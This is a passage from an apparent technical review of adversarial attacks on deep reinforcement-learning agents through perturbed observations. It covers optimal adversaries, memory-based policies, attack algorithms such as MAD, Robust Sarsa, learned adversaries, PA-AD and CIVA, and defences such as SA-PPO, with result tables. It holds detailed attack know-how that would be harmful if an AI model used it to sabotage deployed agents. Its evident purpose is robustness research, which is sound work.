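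The last row of the table, which follows from the same equations, shows the trade-off more clearly. A coin weighted 90% towards A1 beats the fair coin from every starting state. From S1, it is also close to the best that any memoryless policy can guarantee, because the attacker can turn any such policy into a weighted coin by always showing the same observation. More weight on A1 helps an agent that starts in S2 but keeps an agent that starts in S1 there too long.

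### A bound on the damage

Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack costs little if it barely changes the agent's behaviour. They measured the change by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each action. If an agent chooses "up" with probability 0.90 on the true screen and 0.88 on the false one, and "down" otherwise, the distance is 0.02. The bound is

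$$\max_s\,[V^\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s}))$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

The left side is the largest loss over all starting states. The right side is the largest change in behaviour that the attacker can cause in any state, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that does not depend on the policy.

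For $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, that constant is 19,802. The return in such an environment can never exceed 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the action distributions differ by less than about 0.005, or half a percentage point.

In the three-state environment, the bound can be far larger than the actual loss. If an agent chooses A1 with probability 0.50 when it sees S1 and 0.51 when it sees S2 or S3, the distance is 0.01 and the bound allows a loss of 198, but the worst attack causes a loss of about 1. Zhang and colleagues derived the bound from a general inequality about pairs of similar policies, which doesn't account for how much a small change in policy affects the reward in a particular environment.

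The theorem is even less useful for a DQN agent, which puts all its probability on one action. The distance is then 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so a single state where the attacker can switch the action makes the bound vacuous. The theorem mainly served to motivate a training penalty on changes in the agent's behaviour. For that purpose, the direction of the relationship matters more than the size of the constant.

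### What memory adds

The optimal adversary adapts to the agent's policy, but if the attacker must keep its rule, the agent can adapt instead. In the three-state environment, the attacker defeated the ordinary policy by showing the agent S2 when it was in S1, and S1 when it was in either of the other two states. An agent that knows this rule can swap its responses, taking A2 when it sees S2 and A1 when it sees S1, and earn 100 from every starting state. But an attacker that learns of the swap can change its rule again.

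When the attacker's rule is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, and memory becomes useful. If the attacker shows the same observation in two states that call for different actions, the agent may be able to use its earlier observations and actions to tell the states apart.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with a gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from cell to cell. Reaching the target gives +1 and ends the game, while each visit to a trap gives -1. The attacker can report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the agent's true position. Zhang and colleagues computed the agent's policy exactly and stored it as a table with an entry for each cell, so no neural network was involved. Without an attack, the agent walked to the target. Under the optimal adversary, it repeatedly entered a trap and never reached the target. They give its reward as minus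 infinity, which must refer to the undiscounted total, since the discounted return can't fall below -10 with their discount factor of 0.9.

They then held this attacker fixed and solved the resulting problem with SARSOP, a program for small partially observable MDPs. SARSOP produced a controller with eight memory states. Each new observation can change the memory state, which helps determine the next action. With this controller, the agent earned close to the maximum reward despite the attack.

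The comparison slightly favors memory, because the controller faced an attacker whose rule was fixed in advance and aimed at a different policy. Zhang and colleagues offered it as a proof of concept and did not try to solve larger problems this way, because programs of this kind can only handle environments much smaller than those in deep reinforcement learning.

A neural network with memory is easier to obtain, but memory alone does not make an agent robust. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO agents with and without an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained 21 agents of each type, attacked all of them in six ways, and reported results for the agent of each type with median robustness.

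| Task | Worst average return, no memory | Worst average return, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 |
| Ant | -872 | -513 |
| HalfCheetah | -660 | -886 |

The LSTM agents did somewhat better in three tasks and worse in HalfCheetah, another simulated runner. All of these returns are far below the 2,800 to 5,700 that the same LSTM agents averaged without an attack. These agents were never given false observations in training, so training did not reward them for using memory to counter such observations.

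An agent with memory can also defeat an attacker that adapts, at least when the agent knows its starting state. If it starts in S1 of the three-state environment, it can ignore its observations, take A2 once and then always take A1. It only has to remember whether it has already moved. This policy earns 100 whatever the attacker does, compared with about 61 for the best memoryless policy.

The trick fails if the agent doesn't know its starting state. It must begin with A2 to earn 100 from S1, but with A1 to earn 100 from S2. If the attacker shows the same observation in both cases, the agent can't tell which action to take first. Its rewards would soon reveal the state, but the histories in this theory contain only observations and actions. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether policies with memory could restore a best policy for every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues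 (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, returned to the three-state example and proved that they can't.

They also showed that a policy with the highest guaranteed expected return always exists if the numbers of states, actions and observations are finite and the probabilities of the starting states are given. This policy is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither the agent nor the attacker can gain by changing alone. Which policy is best depends on the starting probabilities. In the example, always taking A1 is best if the three states are equally likely starts, with an expected return of about 66.7, but a different policy is better if the agent is certain to start in S1.

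### Weak networks and weak policies

The gridworld agent failed even though it had no neural network, and the Atari agents failed because of changes to their observations that were too small to alter anything in the game. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an agent can be weak in two ways. Its network can extract the wrong features from an observation that still contains all the relevant information, and its policy can rely too heavily on an observation that may be wrong even when the agent reads it perfectly.

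In Pong, changing each pixel by 0.001 leaves the ball clearly visible. If an agent misses the ball because of such a change, its network is faulty, and a better network would fix the problem. In the gridworld, the false observation clearly indicates the wrong cell. Better perception cannot help, because the agent already reads the observation correctly. It needs either memory to detect that an observation is false or a route on which a false observation does less harm.

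*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a route. An agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with lava in some cells. It earns 1 for each step spent at the goal and loses 20 whenever it enters lava. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions, at the top right and bottom left. The ordinary best policy earns 3, but it passes through the top-right region, where an attacker who falsifies the agent's position lowers its return to -100. The defence policy takes an equally short path between the two regions, so the agent still earns 3 and the attacker never gets to act.

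This defence did not reduce the agent's return because an equally short safe path happened to exist. But in the three-state environment, the attacker can act in every state, and a memoryless agent must give up some return in one state to protect itself in another.

Many attacks exploit both weaknesses at once. A false ball in Pong might fool a flawed network, but it might also mislead a perfect one that treats the picture as accurate. A fall in the score doesn't by itself show which weakness caused it. Zhang and colleagues thought the network was probably the main cause in Atari. If so, training that makes the network's output smoother should help more there than in an environment where neighbouring states require different actions.

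### When a best policy does exist

Both of the examples without a neural network rely on the attacker's ability to confuse states that require different actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, asked what happens if it can't. Their consistency assumption is that every observation in $B(s)$ has the same best action as $s$ itself:

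$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s}, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a) \quad \text{for all } \hat{s} \in B(s)$$

Here $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best policy in the ordinary MDP. Under this assumption, an agent that follows $Q^*$ exactly takes the right action whatever the attacker shows it. A best robust policy therefore exists, and it is the ordinary best policy. It is deterministic, needs no memory, and loses no natural return. The result follows almost directly from the assumption, so its usefulness depends on how often the assumption holds.

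Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare. They proved that in environments where $Q^*$ is continuous almost everywhere, a state can violate the assumption only if it lies within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best, or of one of a few points where $Q^*$ jumps. They consider ties almost nonexistent in complex tasks, so they estimate that the share of exceptional states is of order $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the state's number of dimensions. That share would be vanishingly small.

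This estimate looks too optimistic. If $Q^*$ is continuous and the best action changes from "left" to "right" somewhere, the two actions must have equal values along the border where it changes. For example, if the state is a position in a unit square, with "left" best in one half and "right" best in the other, every position within $\epsilon$ of the middle line is exceptional. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 2% of the square, whereas an estimate of order $\epsilon^2$ gives roughly 0.01%.

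A small part of the state space can also matter a lot. For example, an agent balancing a pole spends most of its time near the border between pushing left and pushing right. An attacker would wait for such moments or try to cause them.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the assumption into the definition of the attacker. In their "intrinsic" SA-MDP, the attacker may only show observations that share the true state's best action. A best robust policy then always exists, and they call the difference from the original SA-MDP negligible in complex environments. In the three-state example, however, this restriction removes the whole problem. The attacker has to show S1 truthfully and can only show S2 as S3 or S3 as S2, and A1 is the best action in both. The ordinary policy keeps its return of 100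 because the attack that had reduced it to 0 is no longer allowed.

The assumption is much easier to accept for faint noise on an Atari screen, because the noise doesn't move the ball. In four Atari games, Li and colleagues trained agents that scored nearly the same with and without a ten-step PGD attack. Stronger attacks might have widened the gap, but the agents didn't have to sacrifice natural return to withstand PGD.

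Ordinary training aims at the ordinary best policy, so if that policy is robust in such games, it is odd that the trained agents are so fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. DQN keeps the error in its Q-values small on average, which can hide large errors in many tiny regions. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent errs only in 50 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide. It acts wrongly in 0.05% of states and will look almost perfect in normal play. But no state is more than about 0.01 from one of these intervals, so an attacker who can shift the observed state by 0.01 can cause a mistake almost anywhere.

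They proved that this can happen for any measure of error that averages over states, however small the error is. In the same environment, an agent whose error is small enough in every state can be fooled only near the true border between two actions. The proof shows how a network can be easy to fool when the policy it approximates is not. But it covers only one constructed environment, and doesn't show that the errors of real Atari agents are distributed this way.

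### Attack is easier to compute than defence

McMahan and colleagues compared how much computation the attacker and the defender need. They showed that an attacker can find the best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the environment and the policy. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can learn the best attack in a polynomial number of trials. Both results extend to agents with limited memory, although the written-out policy is then larger because it must list an action for every possible history.

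Defence is harder. McMahan and colleagues model it as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the best response. The agent wants the policy with the highest return after that response. They proved that even an approximate solution is NP-hard to compute if the attacker can falsify observations. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty remains even if neither side has memory.

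The difficulty again comes from partial observability. Even finding a good response to a single fixed attack means solving a partially observable MDP, which is NP-hard. If the attacker can change the agent's actions or move it to another state but can't falsify what it observes, the agent always knows which state it is in. McMahan and colleagues showed that the best defence can then be computed in polynomial time in several settings, including any fully observable environment with a fixed number of steps, provided that rewards take finitely many values. Defending against an attacker who only edits observations is therefore computationally harder than defending against one who can move the agent, even though the second attacker seems far more powerful.

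These results describe how computation grows in the worst case, and are a poor guide to any particular game. NP-hardness doesn't rule out good defences for many environments of practical interest. A polynomial-time guarantee for the attack also has little practical use in Atari, because the number of possible screens is astronomically large.

Kaplowitz and colleagues developed a method for computing approximately best policies with memory, given the probability of starting in each state. They split each time step into two stages. In the first, the attacker picks an observation from $B(s)$ and the agent's move has no effect. In the second, the agent acts and the attacker's move has no effect. Each stage is discounted by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, so a full step is still discounted by $\gamma$. This produces a game in which one player sees everything and the other sees only part, for which a solver already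 existed. They applied the method to small games with known solutions and to the Atari game Freeway, where it planned 12 steps ahead.

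## How is the strongest attack on a given agent found?

In a robot simulator or an Atari game, an attacker can only approximate the optimal adversary. The attacker can choose each false observation separately, or learn from experience which sequence of false observations reduces the agent's total reward most. A trained agent can look robust against one of these methods and fail completely against the other.

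### Spoiling an action or setting a trap

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call an attacker myopic if it does not plan ahead. A myopic attacker keeps the agent from taking its best action at the current step. A planning attacker may let the agent take a fairly good action now because that action leads towards a trap.

Suppose a robot reaches a fork. If it goes straight on, its return will be 10. If it turns left, it enters a dead end and loses time, for a return of 5. If it turns right, it safely follows a narrow path along a cliff, for a return of 9. An attacker that considers only these returns will make the robot turn left, but they are correct only if the attack stops after the fork. If the attacker can also falsify what the robot sees on the cliff path, it can make the robot fall, for a return of -100. An attacker that plans ahead therefore makes the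 robot turn right.

Even a perfect copy of the agent's Q-function doesn't give the strongest attack, because Q-values estimate the return if nobody disturbs the agent after the current action. An attacker who intends to continue needs values that include the effects of its own later interference.

### Attacks that look one step ahead

The simplest of these attacks on agents with continuous actions uses a critic, the network that estimates values during training. It goes back to the 2018 work of Pattanaik and colleagues. The attacker starts from the true state $s$ and repeatedly moves the false observation $\hat{s}$ in the direction that lowers the value of the agent's action:

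$$\hat{s}_{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{B(s)}\left[\hat{s}_k - c\,\nabla_{\hat{s}_k} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}_k))\right]$$

Here $c$ is the step size, and the projection returns the observation to the permitted set. The original version used $Q(\hat{s}_k, \pi(\hat{s}_k))$, with the false observation in both places. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this is a mistake, because the attack can lower the value without changing the agent's action. For example, if a walking robot is upright, an observation that shows it toppling has a low value whatever the motors do, but it does no harm unless the robot also moves differently. In the corrected version, the false observation affects only the choice of action, and the critic evaluates that action in the true state. Zhang and colleagues found that this version worked better.

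Even the corrected attack needs a well-trained critic, because a poorly trained one gives the attacker a useless direction. PPO agents raise another problem because their critic estimates only $V(s)$, the value of a state, and not the value of each action. In their 2020 PPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues therefore had the critic attack minimise $V(\hat{s})$, although they noted that this has the same flaw as the uncorrected formula.

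Their maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It looks for the observation that changes the agent's behaviour most, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the action distributions for $s$ and $\hat{s}$. A PPO agent for MuJoCo usually draws its forces from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$. The attack then maximises

$$(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s}))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(s)-\mu(\hat{s}))$$

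This expression is at its minimum when $\hat{s}=s$, and its gradient there is zero, so ordinary gradient steps would never leave that starting point. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the steps.

MAD is based on a theorem that an attack can do little damage if it barely changes the agent's behaviour. But the theorem doesn't imply that a large change does a lot of damage. A robot may be able to swing an arm wildly and keep walking. On one Walker2d agent in the 2020 tests, MAD lowered the average return only from 4,620 to 4,469, while another attack lowered it to 914.

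That other attack was Robust Sarsa (RS), for which the attacker trains its own critic. It runs the agent undisturbed and records each state, action and reward together with the next state and action. It then fits a Q-function to these records by minimising

$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i',a_i') - Q(s_i,a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \left[Q(s_i,\hat{a})-Q(s_i,a_i)\right]^2$$

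The first sum is the standard Sarsa objective, which makes each value agree with the reward plus the discounted value of what the agent did next. The second penalises the critic if a tiny change in the action changes its estimate sharply. Without that penalty, an error in the critic's estimates might lead the attack to an action that isn't harmful. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums. Once trained, this critic replaces $Q$ in the corrected attack.

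RS works on PPO agents and doesn't depend on how well the agent's own critic was trained. It still requires the policy's gradient. It is also still myopic, because the critic it uses learns the value of each action when no further attacks follow.

### The attacker's own decision process

When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), so a planning attacker can be found with the same tools that train agents. Zhang and colleagues turned this result into a practical attack in 2021.

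Treat the agent and its environment as a single machine. The attacker sees the true state $s$ and presents a false observation $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$. The agent then acts, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability

$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)$$

This probability depends only on the present state and the attacker's choice, as the Markov property requires. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, so its expected value is

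$$\hat{r}(s,\hat{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

These two functions define an MDP in which the false observations are the actions. (Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any observation but give it a prohibitive penalty for leaving $B(s)$, which has the same effect.) Let $W(s)$ be the best expected return the attacker can get from state $s$. It obeys the usual Bellman equation:

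$$W(s) = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \left[\hat{r}(s,\hat{s}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s})\,W(s')\right]$$

Setting $\tilde{V}(s) = -W(s)$ and inserting the definitions of $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{p}$ turns the maximum into a minimum and gives the SA-MDP's equation for the agent's worst-case return. The best policy in the attacker's MDP is therefore the optimal adversary.

In the earlier three-state environment, for example, the attacker's reward is -1 whenever the agent earns a reward and 0 whenever a false observation prevents this. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm would use these rewards to learn by trial and error which observations to show the agent.

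The derivation requires a fixed policy that responds only to the current observation. If the agent has a memory, the attacker must also account for what the memory contains. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their adversary an LSTM when they attacked LSTM agents.

### Learning to attack by trial and error

The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation. At each step, the attacker adds this perturbation to the state and clips the result to the budget. The agent acts on this false observation, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. The attacker stores the state, the perturbation, the negative of the reward and the next state. After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacking network so that it is more likely to output perturbations that hurt the agent.

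The loop uses no gradients from the agent, so the attack is technically black-box, but it still requires a lot of access. The attacker must have the true state and the agent's reward at every step, and be able to practise on the agent for many episodes.

Training an adversary can also go badly, as with any agent. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each agent, with different learning rates and other settings, and reported the most damaging one. For RS, they trained 30 critics and again reported the most damaging attack. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes for their undefended PPO agents.

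| Task | Natural return | Critic | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | -872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | -660 |

In Ant and HalfCheetah, RS nearly stopped the robot, while the learned adversary made it run backwards, which produced the negative returns. Making a robot run backwards probably takes a coordinated series of false observations, which would explain why attacks that choose each observation separately at most stopped it.

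Picking the lowest of up to 200 noisy average returns somewhat exaggerates the damage if the same episodes are used both to select the attack and to report its result. The effect can't be large here, because the gap between the two strongest attacks is 1,140. The Ant agent's return under the learned adversary had a standard deviation of 436 between episodes, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 62.

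Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they named this attack, because a trained network only approximates the best policy. The agent's return under any attack is an upper limit on its true worst-case return. In Hopper, the learned adversary reduced the agent's return to 636, and a later attack reduced it to 160. The first result could easily have been mistaken for the lowest possible return because it varied so little between episodes, with a standard deviation of only 9.

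### Choosing the action before the observation

The learned adversary has to output one number for every number in the observation. This is manageable for Hopper's 11 measurements, but an Atari agent's input has 28,224 values. Almost all possible perturbations of that input are useless to the adversary, so trial and error is a poor way to find a good one.

Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), splits the task between two components. The "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the agent's behaviour should change. The "actor" then uses the agent's gradients to find a permitted observation that causes that change. The search over thousands of observation dimensions is therefore an ordinary gradient search like those used against image classifiers.

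Against a DQN agent, the director names an action. The actor looks for the observation in $B(s)$ that raises the agent's score for this action as far as possible above every other action's. The agent then acts, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses among at most 18 options instead of among images. If the actor can't produce the named action within the budget, the director still observes the result and can learn to name a different action in that situation.

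If the agent samples its actions at random from its policy, the director specifies a direction in which to change the action probabilities. With the actions "up", "stay" and "down", the direction $(-1, 0, 1)$ moves probability from "up" to "down". The components add up to zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The actor then shifts the probabilities as far in this direction as the budget allows. For robots controlled by continuous forces, the director sets a target force for each motor, and the actor searches for the observation whose resulting action is closest to these targets.

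In principle, splitting the attack between a director and an actor doesn't weaken it. A false observation affects the agent only by changing its action probabilities, and Sun and colleagues proved that some optimal attack always pushes the policy as far as possible in some direction. The best director is therefore an optimal adversary when paired with an actor that always finds the observation that pushes the policy furthest in the chosen direction. In practice, the actor uses an approximate gradient search, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attacks that Sun and colleagues ran.

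In their Atari experiments, PA-AD and the earlier learned adversary trained for the same number of steps. The table shows the average scores of DQN agents over 1,000 episodes. The column "Lower the best action" shows results for the objective of Huang and colleagues, which involves no planning.

| Game | Budget | Natural return | Lower the best action | Earlier learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
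| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | -10 | 20 | -21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 202 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |

The earlier learned adversary had almost no effect in most games. It might have improved with much more training, but the comparison shows how much it helps to give the adversary a smaller space of choices. PA-AD lowered the agent's score in Pong to the minimum with perturbations limited to about one-twentieth of an 8-bit brightness step. Like the smallest perturbations of 2017, changes this small would be lost to rounding if the image were stored in 8 bits.

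Planning helped more against some agents than others. In Seaquest, the agent scored 2,337 under a one-step attack with momentum, which carries part of each gradient step over into the next, and 2,304 under PA-AD. A Pong agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored -13 under PA-AD and -11 under the momentum attack, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

On the undefended MuJoCo agents, PA-AD reduced the average return to 160 in Hopper, 804 in Walker2d and -2,580 in Ant, each lower than the earlier learned adversary did. In HalfCheetah the earlier adversary was stronger, reducing the return to -660 compared with PA-AD's -356. Both methods would find the optimal adversary if training worked perfectly, so an evaluator can't predict from theory which will do better on a particular agent. Sun and colleagues recommend PA-AD for evaluators who have the agent's network,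 and the earlier method for black-box attacks on agents with few inputs.

### How weak attacks flatter a defence

Stronger attacks matter most for agents trained to resist attack. SA-PPO, the robust version of PPO that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalises the agent during training if its action changes much under a perturbation. Its results depend heavily on which attack it faces.

| SA-PPO agent | Natural return | MAD | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
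|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | -1,296 |

An evaluator who used only MAD would conclude that the Ant agent was immune, because it scored higher under that attack than with no attack. RS lowers the return to 3,412 and the learned adversary lowers it to 2,511, but the defence still looks fairly successful. With the same budget, PA-AD makes the same agent move backwards.

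MAD is a particularly poor test of SA-PPO, because the training penalises the same quantity that MAD maximises. A good result against MAD therefore mainly confirms that the training reduced that quantity. More generally, a defence can remove the weakness that one attack exploits and still leave the agent vulnerable to an attack with a different objective.

Testing with a weak attack can also put defences in the wrong order. In Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues compared SA-PPO with an agent that had trained against a learned adversary. SA-PPO scored higher under the RS attack (3,808 to 3,239) but lower under the learned adversary (2,908 to 3,663). Each method was represented by a single agent, and scores varied widely between episodes.

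SA-PPO still appears to offer some protection in the table. Its HalfCheetah agent kept about 69% of its return under PA-AD, whereas the ordinary agent lost everything under several attacks, although the SA-PPO agent's natural return was only half as high. The defence can be judged only by the lowest return that any attack has produced so far, and a stronger attack could lower that return further.

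### Attacks since 2025

By 2025, researchers treated the learned adversary and PA-AD as standard reference points. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) credits PA-AD with making learned attacks practical for high-dimensional inputs such as Atari screens. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) also lists a 2024 attack that exploits correlations between time steps. But several newer attacks return to one-step objectives, and their published comparisons often leave out attacks that plan ahead.

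Distribution-aware PGD (DAPGD), which Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, introduced, starts from an objection to ordinary PGD. When PGD attacks an agent with continuous actions, it often samples one action and tries to move the agent away from it, although a neighbouring action may serve the agent just as well. DAPGD instead compares all the action probabilities before and after the perturbation, and maximises their Bhattacharyya distance:

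$$-\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a|\hat{s})\,\pi(a|s)}\,da$$

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical, which makes the distance 0, and approaches 0 as they separate.

This attack is close to MAD, which already compared whole distributions in 2020. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so the same observation maximizes both. The two attacks can differ only if the perturbation also changes the spread of the actions.

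Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on simulated cars in three navigation tasks. It lowered the average reward from 26.0 to 20.0 in the first task, from 42.1 to 33.4 in the second and from 9.1 to 5.4 in the third. The next strongest attack in all three, a version of PGD that uses the KL divergence, lowered the reward to 20.3, 33.8 and 6.5. DAPGD's advantage over it is clear only in the third task. DAPGD also did the most damage to agents trained against PGD, but the comparison included neither RS nor any learned adversary.

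STAR, described in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), uses rewards to train a network that picks out which parts of the observation matter most in each state. The sign of a one-step gradient determines whether to raise or lower each value, and the mask the network produces determines how far. If the mask's setting is 0.75, for example, the important values move by 75% of the budget and the rest by 25%. STAR therefore learns where to attack, whereas PA-AD learns which action to make the agent take.

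In tests on two simulated four-legged robots, STAR reduced Aliengo's reward by 33.9% and ANYmal's by 45.4%. The best of the FGSM and PGD variants reduced them by 28.4% and 38.2%, respectively. These figures are evidence that a learned choice of inputs improves on a uniform attack, but they don't show how STAR compares with PA-AD.

The theory offered for STAR adds little support. Its conditions for a successful attack depend on the sum of the changes in all the actions' probabilities. Probabilities always add to 1, so this sum is zero for every attack. The condition described as necessary therefore always holds, and the one described as sufficient holds only if the attack leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

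*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts from an internal state that it updates with every frame. A perturbation of one frame can therefore fade before it does much harm. The attacker first computes 600 perturbations that lower the critic's estimate of future reward, and extracts the 32 patterns that best summarise them. During the attack, it adjusts only the strength of these patterns, instead of searching all 12,288 pixel values afresh, and smooths the changes from frame to frame.

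With a budget of 24/255, CIVA cut the agent's Pong score from 21 to 3, while MAD cut it to 7, PA-AD to 17 and DAPGD to 19. In a walking task, CIVA lowered the return from 952 to 704, PA-AD to 787 and MAD only to 935, so MAD was the second-strongest attack in Pong but the weakest in the walking task. Each figure is an average over five episodes, and the attacks began only at step 200 of 1,000, which gave the agent time to collect points first. The results are therefore not comparable with the score of -21 to which PA-AD reduced DQN using a budget about 1/470 as large.

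CIVA minimises the critic's value for the false observation. Zhang and colleagues had criticised this objective in 2020 because an observation can look bad without causing a bad action, and one of Wang's tests supports their criticism. When the attacker used the same objective but could change every pixel freely, the walking agent lost only 12.6% of its return, compared with 26.1% when the attacker was limited to the 32 patterns. The free search could have found every perturbation that the limited one found, so either its eight gradient steps per frame were too few, or a lower estimate from the critic does not reliably mean a lower return. Either way, a better search or objective might produce a stronger attack on the same agent.

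## How can an agent be trained to withstand perturbed observations?

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the agent while it is still learning. The method came from image classification, where the trainer perturbs a picture of a cat and teaches the network to label it "cat" anyway. Early attempts to apply it directly to reinforcement learning mostly failed against strong attacks. Later defences either penalise the agent for reacting to small perturbations, train it against an opponent that learns alongside it, or estimate how well it would do under attack and train it to raise that estimate.

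### Training on attacked observations

Kos and Song reported an early success in 2017. They took an A3C agent that had mastered Pong and kept training it with random noise or FGSM perturbations added to every frame. Once the agent played well again, they froze its weights and attacked it with FGSM. Agents retrained on strong enough noise or perturbations withstood the attack, even when it changed the frames by much more or less than the retraining had. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that slower attacks that use optimisation to find a perturbation might still succeed.

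In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training with stronger attacks. They trained DQN agents with half of all frames under attack. In Pong, the trained agent scored -21 against a ten-step PGD attack, the same as an ordinary agent, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10. In Freeway, the score without an attack fell from 34 to 25, and the score under attack stayed at 0.

The PPO agents fared even worse. With half the training steps under attack, the Hopper agent's natural return fell from 3,168 to 174. The strongest attack reduced its return to 42, whereas the ordinary agent earned 734 under the strongest attack against it. With every training step under attack, the Hopper agent learned almost nothing and earned a natural return of 6.

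This kind of training doesn't always make natural return collapse. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021, again training against a critic-based attack, their Hopper agent kept a natural return of 2,755. But its return under the strongest attack was only 291, less than half the ordinary agent's 636. The damage to natural return therefore depends on the details of training, although in both studies agents trained this way remained weak under strong attacks.

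Training against attacks is difficult partly because an agent has no labels. When a classifier misreads a perturbed image of a cat, the label immediately provides the right answer, but an agent has to discover the right action through reward, and the attack can keep it from ever reaching the states that give reward. If a false observation makes Hopper fall in its first few steps, the episode ends, and the agent's experience consists largely of falls. It learns little about walking from them, so it falls again in the next episode.

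In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) use the example of a narrow bridge to show why one perturbation strength may not suit every situation in training. In an open field, an agent can recover from a badly corrupted observation because nearby positions lead to similar futures. On the bridge, the same corruption can make crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If the only route to the goal crosses the bridge, the agent never sees the reward and has nothing to learn from. But a perturbation weak enough for the bridge may be too weak to teach the agent anything in the field.

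The attacks used in training were also poor. The 2020 PPO agents trained against the flawed critic attack, so they may have seen many observations that the critic rated as bad without learning to resist the ones that change their behaviour.

### Penalising changes in behaviour

Zhang and colleagues instead let the agent act on true observations during training, and add a penalty for the largest change in behaviour that any observation in $B(s)$ could cause. They derived the penalty from their bound on the damage an attack can do. The bound depends on the worst state, but the penalty sums the changes over all the states the agent visited, which is easier to optimise.

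For a PPO agent whose forces have mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty uses the same quantity that the MAD attack maximises:

$$\mathcal{R}_{PPO} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} (\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))$$

Suppose a robot's policy samples the force of its one motor from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the worst permitted observation shifts the mean force by 0.1. The penalty for that state is half the square of 0.1/0.5, or 0.02. SA-PPO minimises the usual PPO loss plus $\kappa$ times the total penalty, where $\kappa$ is a weight the experimenter chooses.

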